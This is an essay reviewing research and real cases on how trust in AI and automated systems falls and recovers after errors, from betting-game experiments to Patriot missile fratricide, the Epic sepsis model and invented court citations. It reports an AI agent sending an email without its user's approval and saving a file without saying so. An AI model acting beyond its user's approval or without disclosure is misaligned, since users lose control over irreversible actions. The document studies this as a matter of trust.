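When people choose a forecaster only once, researchers can see that they turned away from a system, but not whether they would have come back. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people play a betting game of 60 questions. For each question, participants saw an AI's answer and how confident it was, guessed whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that guess, and then learned the result. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

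The simulated AI was normally right 70 per cent of the time, and its confidence was a useful guide, ranging from 45 to 85 per cent for right answers and from 20 to 55 per cent for wrong ones. After ten questions like this, it gave one group five wrong answers in a row, each with a confidence of 70 to 100 per cent. It then returned to normal for the remaining 45 questions.

This group bet about 5 cents on average and judged the answers correctly 78 per cent of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89 per cent for people who had seen only normal questions. Their bets did not recover, averaging 5.4 cents up to question 40 and 5.3 cents after it.

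However, one confident error wasn't enough to do this. It lowered bets by half a cent, which could well be chance, and nine errors lowered them no more than five did. The AI was already wrong on 30 per cent of normal questions, so one more wrong answer can't have stood out much. Trust falls much further in the invented model, where five failures in a row would take it from 0.90 to 0.15, while these people cut their bets by less than a third.

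The bets are also an imperfect measure of trust, because a participant who was certain an answer was wrong could bet ten cents that it was. A low bet means the person wasn't sure whether to believe the AI. After the five errors, participants seem to have been less able to use the AI's confidence figure as a guide, and they earned 4.0 cents a question instead of 5.2. Five correct answers given with very low confidence reduced earnings almost as much, to 4.2 cents. People can apparently lose trust in a system that misstates its own reliability, even when its answers are correct.

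Peters and Scharlau found a much better recovery. In four experiments, their 131 participants sorted geometric shapes into two categories or distinguished real photographs from AI-generated ones. They first did this alone and then, on another day, with advice they thought came from an AI. The accuracy of the advice was about 90 per cent for the first 72 images, fell to 75, 60 and then 45 per cent over the next 72, and returned to 90 per cent for the last 72.

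On a scale where 0 is the score expected from guessing, people averaged 0.95 on their own. With advice, they scored about 2.0 before the run of bad advice, between 1.3 and 1.4 during it, and 2.0 again afterwards. They could hardly have returned to 2.0 without using the advice again, so the bad run did not put them off using it for long. It is unclear whether they continued to distrust it, because according to the paper's abstract, trust rose and distrust fell after the advice got worse, but according to its discussion, the opposite happened.

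The results may differ because the errors were easier to notice in the betting game. Participants in that study learned after every question whether the AI had been right, and the errors came one after another. In the image experiments, participants apparently had to work out for themselves which advice was wrong, and the errors were mixed with correct advice. Peters and Scharlau cite Wang and colleagues (2024), who found that consecutive errors damage trust more than the same number of errors spread out.

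People in both experiments had to keep looking at the AI's answers, which made it easier for them to regain trust than it would be for a doctor who no longer opens the reports. But the betting game took less than seven minutes on average, so it can't show how trust changes over months. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might dampen strong feelings of trust or mistrust.

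### Whether distrust spreads from one task to another

In the invented model, a person has a single level of trust for the whole system. If a doctor instead had separate levels for adults and children, the software's errors on children would not affect her trust in its readings of adults.

Real people seem to fall somewhere in between. In another version of their game, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with mathematics and put the confident errors into only one of the two. Bets on the affected type fell by 0.94 cents and bets on the other by 0.53 cents, or 56 per cent as much. To include this in the invented model, we can suppose that results on the badly chosen tasks count 56 per cent as much towards trust in the routine work as results on the routine work itself.

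| How much results on the badly chosen tasks count | Where trust in the routine work settles |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.76 |
| 56 per cent | 0.59 |
| Fully | 0.51 |

On these numbers, partial spread does about two-thirds as much damage as complete spread. The participants had an advantage, though, because each question was labeled by type. The hospital's doctors can tell a child's scan from an adult's, but they may not know that this is the difference that matters.

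Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied how trust varies when one system does many kinds of work. They gave 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech five tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated it from 1 to 5.

| Task, in order | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask before acting |
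|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Trust fell sharply for the email task and recovered on the next one. All students did the tasks in the same order, which Pochampally and colleagues list as a weakness because practice or novelty could have affected the ratings. But the fixed order helps show whether distrust spread. If the email had lowered the students' trust in the agent as a whole, their next rating should also have been low, but it was the highest of the five.

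This counts against a model with one level of trust, but the study was small and the agent did no harm, because the email went to a test account. A student might not have regained trust by the next task if the agent had sent an embarrassing message to their actual professor.

### Acting without permission

The email task also left students dissatisfied for a reason that had little to do with the agent's ability. All 20 objected that the agent had sent the message without checking with them first, although most thought the message was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret. They distinguish it from "automation surprise", in which pilots could not understand what the cockpit automation had done or why, whereas the students understood what the agent had done.

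A badly written email is a failure of ability, one of the three bases of trust that Mayer and colleagues describe. Sending it without approval is closer to a failure of integrity, another of the three, because the agent broke a rule the user cared about, and better writing wouldn't fix that.

The email task doesn't cleanly separate the two. Its success rating was the lowest of the five, so some of the lost trust may reflect the quality of the work. The instructions also told students to have the email sent, and one student who acknowledged asking for this still thought the agent should have stopped for a review. The students may have objected to losing the chance to change their minds more than to a breach of their instructions.

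In the planning task, the agent saved a schedule to a file without mentioning it, and eight of the 20 students were surprised. Trust in that task was still 3.85, so an undisclosed action doesn't always lower trust much. Pochampally and colleagues think the email was different because nobody could take it back and another person would see it. They did not vary those two features separately, so they can't tell which one mattered.

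How far distrust should spread depends on the kind of failure. The software's errors on children are weak evidence that it misreads adults. But an agent that sends an email without approval might do something similar in any task where it has the same access, so a user has reason to be wary in all of them.

The students' response was fairly measured. At the end, 18 of the 20 rated the agent as riskier than an ordinary chatbot, and 14 rated it as more capable. None refused to use it again, but nine would limit it to low-risk personal tasks, which in the terms of the five-link claim reduces the agent's opportunity. The students' caution may not have come from the email, since 15 of the 20 had worried about security and unintended actions before they started.

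### Spread to people and to other systems

Patients usually deal with a doctor who uses the hospital's software, not with the software itself, and either may catch the other's mistake. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied this kind of arrangement with 157 people who played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid choice and then discovered the error in one of three ways: by consulting a rule book, by asking an AI assistant to check, or through an automatic alert from the AI. Every participant ended up with a valid timetable.

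People who saw the adviser make an error trusted the adviser less and were less willing to return. Although the error was only a missed rule, they also gave the adviser lower ratings for integrity and benevolence as well as expertise. Disappointment with software could turn into distrust in a similar way. People who see it fail for lack of ability may conclude that its maker is careless or dishonest, even with no other evidence.

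However, catching the error didn't significantly raise trust in the AI assistant, and the error itself didn't significantly lower it.

In a second study, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg and asked them to imagine being the patient. The technician made either two errors, which a reference book or an AI helped to correct, or none. The researchers then combined the results with those from the advising study. Across all 323 people, errors lowered all eight ratings of the human expert. Among the 219 who had seen an AI, the errors had no significant effect on trust in the AI or in the human and AI as a team. (The researchers did not test directly whether the effect on the human was larger than the effect on the AI.)

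Confidence in a machine may also spread to its user. In the ultrasound study, people rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 out of 7 when an AI monitored the scan automatically, compared with 4.61 with no AI and 4.99 when the technician had to ask for its help. The advising study showed no such difference.

Both studies test the effects of human error. The AI was right every time it stepped in, so the results can't show what happens to trust in a doctor when the software is wrong. Studies of that reverse case seem scarce, and Kim and colleagues list it as a question for future research.

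An AI's error may reduce a patient's trust in the doctor who used it, or leave that trust intact if people blame only whoever made the mistake. Kim and colleagues think their participants held the human expert responsible for the advice as a whole. If so, a patient would blame the doctor for the software's errors too, because the doctor chose to rely on it. The researchers inferred this from the trust ratings and did not ask anyone about responsibility. A 2013 study by Shaffer and colleagues, which Dietvorst and colleagues cite, gives their interpretation some support. It found that people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than for seeking it from a person.

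If the second guess is right, a doctor might avoid AI that she considers accurate in her own work because she expects patients to blame her for its mistakes.

There is even less evidence on whether distrust spreads from one AI product to another. The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues found a slight effect on people's general view of AI, but nobody offered participants a different AI tool afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether they would have turned one down.

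### When distrust is useful

A doctor has good reason to distrust software on children's scans when it gets 30 in 100 of them wrong. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* argues that people need some distrust alongside their trust. Trust simplifies a decision by letting a person take advice at face value, but to recognise and reject bad advice, she also needs reasons to doubt it.

Explanations can give people reasons to trust an AI less. In an example from an early study of explanation methods by Ribeiro and colleagues, an explanation showed that an AI had based its decision on a wrong causal relation. An explanation that lowers trust may therefore be working properly, although many researchers assess explanations by whether they raise trust.

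Encouraging general distrust works less well. Peters and Scharlau told some participants to remain cautious, treat their intuition as a guide to possible errors, and decide each time whether to follow the advice. These participants accepted wrong advice 44.2 per cent of the time, compared with 46.0 per cent for those given neutral instructions. They also benefited slightly less from correct advice, and overall the AI improved their performance by 0.85 points, compared with 0.89 for the neutral group. The instruction helped in only one of the four experiments.

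A vague warning leaves people to guess where the errors are. Suppose the hospital's doctors have time to check 200 of the month's 1,000 scans carefully, and the software has misread 40 of the 800 adult scans and 60 of the 200 children's scans. If the doctors are equally suspicious of every scan and check 200 at random, they will find about 20 errors. If they distrust the children's scans specifically and check those, they will find 60, about three times as many for the same amount of checking.

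People must also be able to recognise errors. Pochampally and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Virk and Liu, in which business users who couldn't program often missed critical flaws when an AI wrote code to analyse data for them, even after being warned that it made mistakes. Warnings may work better if they stay in view. Peters and Scharlau cite a 2024 study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance.

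Companies can't always rely on users to be skeptical of AI output. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) describes a lawsuit in Germany over false statements in Google's AI overviews, the summaries shown with its search results. Google argued that users already knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court rejected that defence in 2026 because readers had no warning that the content was unreliable.

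Distrust of a whole system can also be justified, for instance if the manufacturer hid the software's poor results on children. But the doctors could settle their doubts about its success rate for adults by comparing its readings of one month's 800 adults with the patients' eventual diagnoses. This would give them the rate to within about one and a half percentage points.

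## Cases from medicine, the military, law and public services

Most experiments on trust last a few days at most, and participants rarely stand to lose more than a small bonus. Real systems run for years and their failures can kill people, but nobody randomly assigns hospitals or missile crews to use them. Evidence about real deployments comes mainly from inquiries, audits, court rulings and studies of old records. These usually establish what a system did and how people responded, but seldom what anyone expected or felt, so disappointment and distrust often have to be inferred from later decisions.

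### The Patriot missile system

The US Army's Patriot system tracks objects in the air by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at hostile ones. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, describes how the Army came to depend on the automatic mode. Engineers adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes are much more likely, and the Army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode.

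That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step, so crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no accidents. Hawley writes that the Army congratulated itself, became complacent and came to trust the automatic mode more than it should have.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system did very well at defending against ballistic missiles, its intended job. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people.

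In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or one in every 20,500. But they engaged only nine real missiles, so friendly aircraft made up two of their 11 targets (18 per cent). The Defense Science Board thought the largely automatic protocol would suit a heavy missile attack, but this war had more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

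The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs the first accident. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria were very broad because they were based on many such missiles from around the world. The Patriot crew checked for an identification signal, got no reply and fired. They had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry, although Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft once its path changed.

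The inquiry partly blamed the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but Hawley found that this information was never added to the training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

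Trust was only one of many causes. The Patriot crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture. Nobody had loaded one set of identification codes, and the Tornado's own identification system had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The inquiry lists eight contributory factors, and trust comes up in only one of them, firing doctrine and training. The Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification, which counts as over-reliance under the narrow definition, but they followed their rules of engagement and had little other information. Not every operator trusted the system blindly. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery and described operators wondering whether the targets on their screens were real.

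After the Tornado accident, commanders became more cautious about Patriot. Units left it in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. Interference then made the radar report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered units to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the units were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found an F-18 instead of a missile.

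The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get authorisation, so in Hawley's view the decision removed Patriot from combat. This is close to the last link of the five-link claim, because Patriot could no longer do a task it had done well all nine times. By luck, no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

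Patriot is the best case for the claim that over-reliance leads to a loss of trust, but the Army was the one that relied on it too much, and the Air Force was the one that took away its authority to fire. We can only infer distrust from that order, and the Air Force may simply have judged that the risk to aircraft now outweighed the risk from missiles. If Iraq had few missiles left, the restriction was sensible even for someone who thought Patriot was excellent at stopping them.

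The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success and recommended giving operators more control. The Army kept the system, added oversight of firing decisions and began teaching crews to question its classifications. Hawley considers the most important change to be accepting that the system isn't always right, which is a better calibrated form of trust. But training was not substantially longer by 2017, and in tests of new software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003.

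### A warning system for sepsis

The Epic Sepsis Model did poorly at the task hospitals bought it for. Epic sells electronic patient record systems, and the model uses the records to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had already installed it when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. The researchers described their study as the first independent validation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

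Researchers tested Epic's sepsis model at a hospital by measuring the area under the curve. This is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's documentation reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the hospital's chosen alert threshold, the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases and gave a false alarm in 17 per cent of the other stays.

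Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At those rates, the model would catch about 840 cases, miss about 1,710, and raise about 6,100 false alarms. Roughly seven in eight alarms would be false.

Epic and the researchers partly disagreed about what the task was. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins. Epic relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Like "good at X-rays", "predicts sepsis" is too vague to describe an ability, because a model can be fairly good at predicting which patients a hospital will bill for sepsis and much worse at warning a doctor in time.

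The study documents overextension, since hospitals were using the model for a task at which it often failed. Over-reliance, such as a nurse no longer looking for sepsis because no alert had appeared, is harder to establish. The experiment with nursing students suggests that misleading predictions can affect people's judgement like this, but the accuracy figures can't show whether it happened on these wards, because staff also recognise sepsis without software.

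With seven false alarms for every true one, staff may well have ignored the alerts from the start, which would be Parasuraman and Riley's direct route from abuse to disuse. It would also be hard to say who was disappointed. A manager who had read Epic's documentation had reason to be disappointed by 0.63, but it might not have surprised a nurse who had silenced alerts for a year.

In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended training it on a hospital's own data before use, which would fit it better to that hospital's patients. A better accuracy score wouldn't show whether staff trusted the new version more.

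### Invented citations in court

Many lawyers now use chatbots to find earlier rulings that support their arguments, but chatbots can invent rulings that look real. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about invented rulings. He explains in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that an AI can easily imitate citations because they always follow the same format, and that the only way to know whether a case exists is to look it up.

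Specialised legal tools search real documents before answering, which makes them hallucinate (make things up) less often but doesn't stop it. Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that such tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Newer tools may do better. Most of the lawyers and litigants in Charlotin's database used ordinary chatbots, mainly ChatGPT.

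The first famous case came in 2023, when a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls suspecting that the publicity would stop other lawyers from making the same mistake, which he now calls naive. Langham (2026) counts 11 such cases in US filings in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 up to late July. Vaquill (2026) reports that a database of such cases held 2,184 worldwide by 10 October 2026.

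These figures mostly cover cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so they leave out any that nobody caught. They can also rise because judges and opposing lawyers have started checking more carefully. The increase may have stopped. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of cases fell in the second and third quarters of 2026.

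The fall in errors doesn't seem to come from lawyers giving up on AI. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96 per cent of summer associates, law students working at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. If errors are falling while use grows, lawyers are probably checking more or using better tools. Summer associates are a small, young part of the profession, though, and older lawyers may have reacted differently.

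Court rulings describe over-reliance in more detail than most studies can. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Ave.*, a New York trademark case, a lawyer cited 60 cases in one brief, 14 of which didn't exist. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), he found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but never checked the citations himself. When the judge ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and so did his next brief. In February 2026 the judge found that he had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment against his client. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

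A lawyer in Louisiana kept trusting AI after seeing it fail. A clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft of his brief. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge then found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented. According to the court's order of May 2026, the lawyer believed the output was accurate. He apparently treated the earlier errors as typos that the same system could fix.

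General knowledge of the risk didn't help much. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a partner at an Illinois law firm who said she knew AI could hallucinate but not that it could invent case law. She and others at the firm had published articles about the dangers of using AI without verification. She also knew that colleagues would review her work, but the lead lawyer didn't consider checking the cases part of his final review. The firm had once required approval before anyone used AI in a brief, but had since relaxed this to a duty to review the output meticulously, and nobody made that check. In December 2025 a court ordered the firm to pay $50,000 and the partner $10,000.

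Courts sometimes can only infer that AI was involved. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, in which a New York lawyer had cited many nonexistent cases in two briefs. She told the court that she normally checks every citation by hand. The judge replied that any such check would have exposed the fakes immediately, and ordered her to pay $2,500. She never explained where the citations had come from, so although the invented cases and the lack of checking are documented, her reliance on AI is a very plausible guess.

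Lawyers may keep taking the risk partly because checking costs more than they expect to lose. Suppose a lawyer needs five hours, worth $1,500, to look up 60 citations. If one careless brief in 20 draws a $2,500 fine, skipping the check costs her $125 on average. If one in 20 instead led to a bill like the one in *Flycatcher*, the average cost would be about $1,940, and checking would be cheaper. These odds are invented, but even lawyers and litigants who are caught are often not fined. Langham counts monetary sanctions in 97 of the 524 US cases from 2025, fewer than one in five.

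Lawyers also aren't the people most likely to distrust AI after one of these failures. Judges and opponents discover the errors and tend to blame whoever signed the brief, so the lawyer loses other people's trust but can carry on trusting the AI. Charlotin says such a lawyer's "credibility is in tatters", although some still win because they were right about the law. The blame fits Kim and colleagues' guess that people hold the human expert responsible for the advice as a whole.

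Judges complain in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) that invented citations distract from the merits of a case. Yet their response has focused on making lawyers check AI's output. The *Flycatcher* judge wrote that her court "does not oppose the use of AI to assist in legal research and writing", provided that lawyers verify the result. One US state has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited, which still allows lawyers to use AI to find cases. But Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite standing orders, ethics opinions and courses for lawyers.

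Most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people who represent themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. For them, the alternative to a chatbot may be no legal research at all. Such a person might sensibly keep using a tool she knows is wrong a quarter of the time, but she would still be over-relying on it if she filed its citations without looking them up.

### Dropped before anyone relied on it

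Unlike the lawyers who kept using AI after over-relying on it, some organisations abandoned AI systems without evidence of over-reliance. In October 2013 MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston and IBM announced the Oncology Expert Advisor, decision support software for cancer treatment that ran on IBM's Watson. Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* reports that the hospital put the project on hold in late 2016, after it had cost more than $62.1 million.

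The known facts about MD Anderson's abandoned collaboration with IBM Watson fit other explanations as well as they fit the story sometimes told, of inflated expectations followed by disillusionment. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reports that an audit found the hospital had skirted its university system's purchasing rules. That doesn't show that the software gave bad advice, let alone that doctors followed it. MD Anderson was also looking for other contractors that might replace IBM, which suggests that any distrust was of the supplier or the deal rather than of decision support in general.

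Air traffic control offers a clearer example of people who distrusted a system before they had relied on it. In the 1990s the US Federal Aviation Administration gave up its Advanced Automation System, which was not AI in the current sense, after spending more than $3.5 billion on it. Hawley attributes this to controllers' reluctance to accept the system and to tests suggesting that it might not be reliable enough. The test results gave the controllers good reason for their doubts.

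An early veto like this is easy to mistake for abandonment at the end of the five-link chain, since both leave an organisation with an expensive system that nobody uses. If staff rejected the system after it failed at work beyond its ability, a narrower task might bring them back, but there may be no narrower task to offer if they rejected it because it failed tests of the task it was built for.

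### Child protection and policing

Staff can also notice a tool's mistakes and respond case by case. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a US child welfare hotline where workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Software gave them a risk score for each case, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

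The consultants who used GPT-4 on the brand strategy case did the opposite. The hotline workers had information of their own, including what the caller had told them, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. The Patriot crew had little besides the radar display. But independent information only helps people who use it, and the lawyer in *Flycatcher* could have looked up all 60 of his cases.

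In the hotline study, workers selectively rejected wrong scores, as well-calibrated users should. The study doesn't show that they caught every bad score, or how they would have reacted to a well-publicised mistake that harmed a child. After such a case, a worker might fear blame for overriding a high score more than for following a wrong one, and so rely on the software more.

Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*, describes a police officer in England who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother in a case of grievous bodily harm. The officer asked it to write a victim personal statement, which tells the court how a crime has affected someone, and said the statement should achieve the highest possible sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement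 in this way, and the officer lost frontline duties.

Copilot may have been able to write a moving statement, but the statement was supposed to express what the victim wanted to say, and a better writer, human or artificial, would have made the problem worse. An organisation can therefore give a system too large a role even when the task is within its ability. The court's objection would stand even if Copilot never made another factual mistake, so the case isn't an example of losing trust in a system because it performed poorly.

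### The cases compared

Only the Patriot case comes close to showing over-reliance followed by a loss of trust, and even there the Army kept the system. The court cases are the best evidence of over-reliance, but they give the least support for a later loss of trust, since use of AI seems to have grown. MD Anderson and the Federal Aviation Administration abandoned their systems without any documented over-reliance.

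None of these cases clearly shows people regaining trust after a system's task was narrowed. Patriot comes closest, because the Army kept it in service with tighter control over firing, but the restrictions were still in place 14 years later. Courts that allow AI research with human verification have also narrowed the AI's authority, though most of their lawyers had never stopped using it.

Like the database of AI incidents, this selection is heavily biased towards public failures. Nobody would hold an inquiry if a hospital quietly stopped using X-ray software for children and kept it for adults. Charlotin's database would not include a lawyer who found one invented case, checked the rest and never used a chatbot again.

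In the table, "documented" means that an inquiry, ruling, test or study established the link, and "inferred" means that later events suggest it.

| Case | Overextension | Over-reliance | Disappointment | Distrust | Abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Documented | Documented, as one cause among several | Inferred | Inferred from limits on firing | Partial: the Air Force withheld authority to fire, and the Army kept the system |
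| Epic Sepsis Model | Documented | Not shown | Inferred from the gap between claimed and measured accuracy | Not shown | Not shown: Epic revised the model |
| Invented court citations | Documented | Documented in several rulings | Documented for judges, not for the lawyers who used AI | Documented, mostly towards lawyers | No: use appears to have grown |
| Watson at MD Anderson | Not shown | Not shown | Inferred | Inferred, possibly only towards IBM | Documented |
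| Advanced Automation System | Tests suggested it was not reliable enough | None found | Not shown | Documented as reluctance from the start | Documented |
| Child welfare scores | Documented for wrong scores | Limited: staff followed wrong scores less often | Not shown | Selective | Not shown |
| Police use of Copilot | A matter of authority, not ability | Not shown | Not shown | The court objected to the practice | The court ruled out this use |

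## Fitting tasks to ability and repairing trust

The managers of the imaginary hospital could have found out with a small test that their software was bad at reading children's scans. Suppose they had run it on 30 old scans of children whose eventual diagnoses they knew, and it had read 21 correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate would be 52 to 83 per cent, entirely below the radiologists' 88 per cent. A test like this stops the sequence at its first step, before anyone has relied on the software. Measures that act on the later steps are harder because they have to change how busy people behave.

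### Testing and widening in stages

It is much easier to show that a system is unfit for a task than to show that it is fit. To be 95 per cent confident that a system is right more than 99 per cent of the time, a tester needs about 300 cases in a row without an error. The cases also have to come from the place where people will use the system. Researchers found that the Epic Sepsis Model performed poorly when they ran it on one hospital's own patients, but by then hundreds of hospitals had installed it.

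A hospital can also give software authority in stages and state in advance what success rate each stage requires. The required rates in this example are invented, and the lower end of the confidence interval for the software's success rate must reach them.

| Stage | What the software does | Success rate required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads scans in the background, and no doctor sees the results | None |
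| 2 | Sorts the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist | 60% |
| 3 | Advises a doctor who has already recorded a reading | 85% |
| 4 | Decides alone, and a doctor checks a random sample | 92% |

After a month in the background, the software has read scans from 800 adults and 200 children. If it was right for 95 per cent of the adults, the confidence interval runs from about 93 to 96 per cent, which is high enough for every stage. If it was right for 70 per cent of the children, the interval runs from about 63 to 76 per cent, so it may only sort their scans. The hospital grants authority for one kind of scan at a time, so the doctors never have to decide whether they trust the software in general.

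These figures cover only the software. Doctors using it may do better or worse than either would alone, so at stage 3 the hospital also has to measure the doctors' final readings. A long run of successes at one stage can make people careless at the next, so doctors should check every reading when a new stage begins. The US Army came to trust Patriot's automatic mode after a war without accidents, which is a much weaker basis for trust than a measured success rate.

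Staging is slow, and the hospital has to repeat its tests whenever the manufacturer changes the software. Trials comparing staging with handing over a whole job at once seem to be lacking, so the argument for staging is based mostly on what has gone wrong without it.

### Handing cases back

A system will do better on some cases than on others, even on a task that suits it. If it can estimate how likely it is to be right, it can abstain when that estimate falls below a threshold and hand the case back to a person.

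The best threshold depends on how good that person is. Let *p* be the probability that the software is right about a scan and *q* the probability that a radiologist would be. Let *L* be the harm from a wrong reading and *k* the cost of the radiologist's time. If the software answers, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)·*L*. If it hands the scan back, the expected cost is (1 − *q*)·*L* + *k*. The software should therefore answer when

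*p* ≥ *q* − *k*/*L*

The threshold is 88 per cent when *q* = 0.88 and the radiologist's time is not counted. It falls to 83 per cent if a reading costs a twentieth as much as an error.

Suppose the software reports 98 per cent confidence on 600 of the month's 1,000 scans, 91 per cent on 200, 75 per cent on 120 and 50 per cent on 80, and that its answers are correct at those rates. Raising the confidence threshold reduces coverage, the share of scans the software answers, but also reduces the error rate on the scans it does answer.

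| Lowest confidence at which the software answers | Coverage | Software's errors | Radiologists' errors on the rest | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100 (10% of its answers) | 0 | 100 |
| 75% | 92% | 60 (6.5%) | 10 | 70 |
| 91% | 80% | 30 (3.8%) | 24 | 54 |
| 98% | 60% | 12 (2%) | 48 | 60 |

The strictest threshold makes the software look best, but the hospital makes more errors with it than with the 91 per cent threshold. This is because the strictest threshold sends radiologists 200 scans that the software would have read with 91 per cent accuracy, and radiologists read only 88 per cent of them correctly.

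The example assumes that radiologists do as well on the scans they get back as on any others, but those scans are probably harder. If radiologists are right on only 70 per cent of them, answering at 91 per cent and above produces 90 errors in total, compared with 84 when answering at 75 per cent and above.

Abstention also fails if the confidence figures are wrong, which is most likely on unfamiliar cases. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) note in *Plan-Then-Execute* that AI systems perform poorly on data unlike their training data. The hospital's software might assign the same confidence to a child's scan as to an adult's, so a confidence threshold can't replace a rule that sends all children's scans to a radiologist.

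The same paper cites research in which teams benefited more consistently when the AI chose which cases to give to people than when people chose which to give to the AI. This fits the evidence that people are poor at guessing where an AI system is weak. People still have to choose the threshold for handing over cases and check the confidence figures, so the finding doesn't justify letting the system set its own limits.

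### Making people think first

Designers can try to stop people from automatically accepting an AI's advice. One way is to add a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts a quick decision and makes the user think, for example by asking for her own answer before showing her the AI's.

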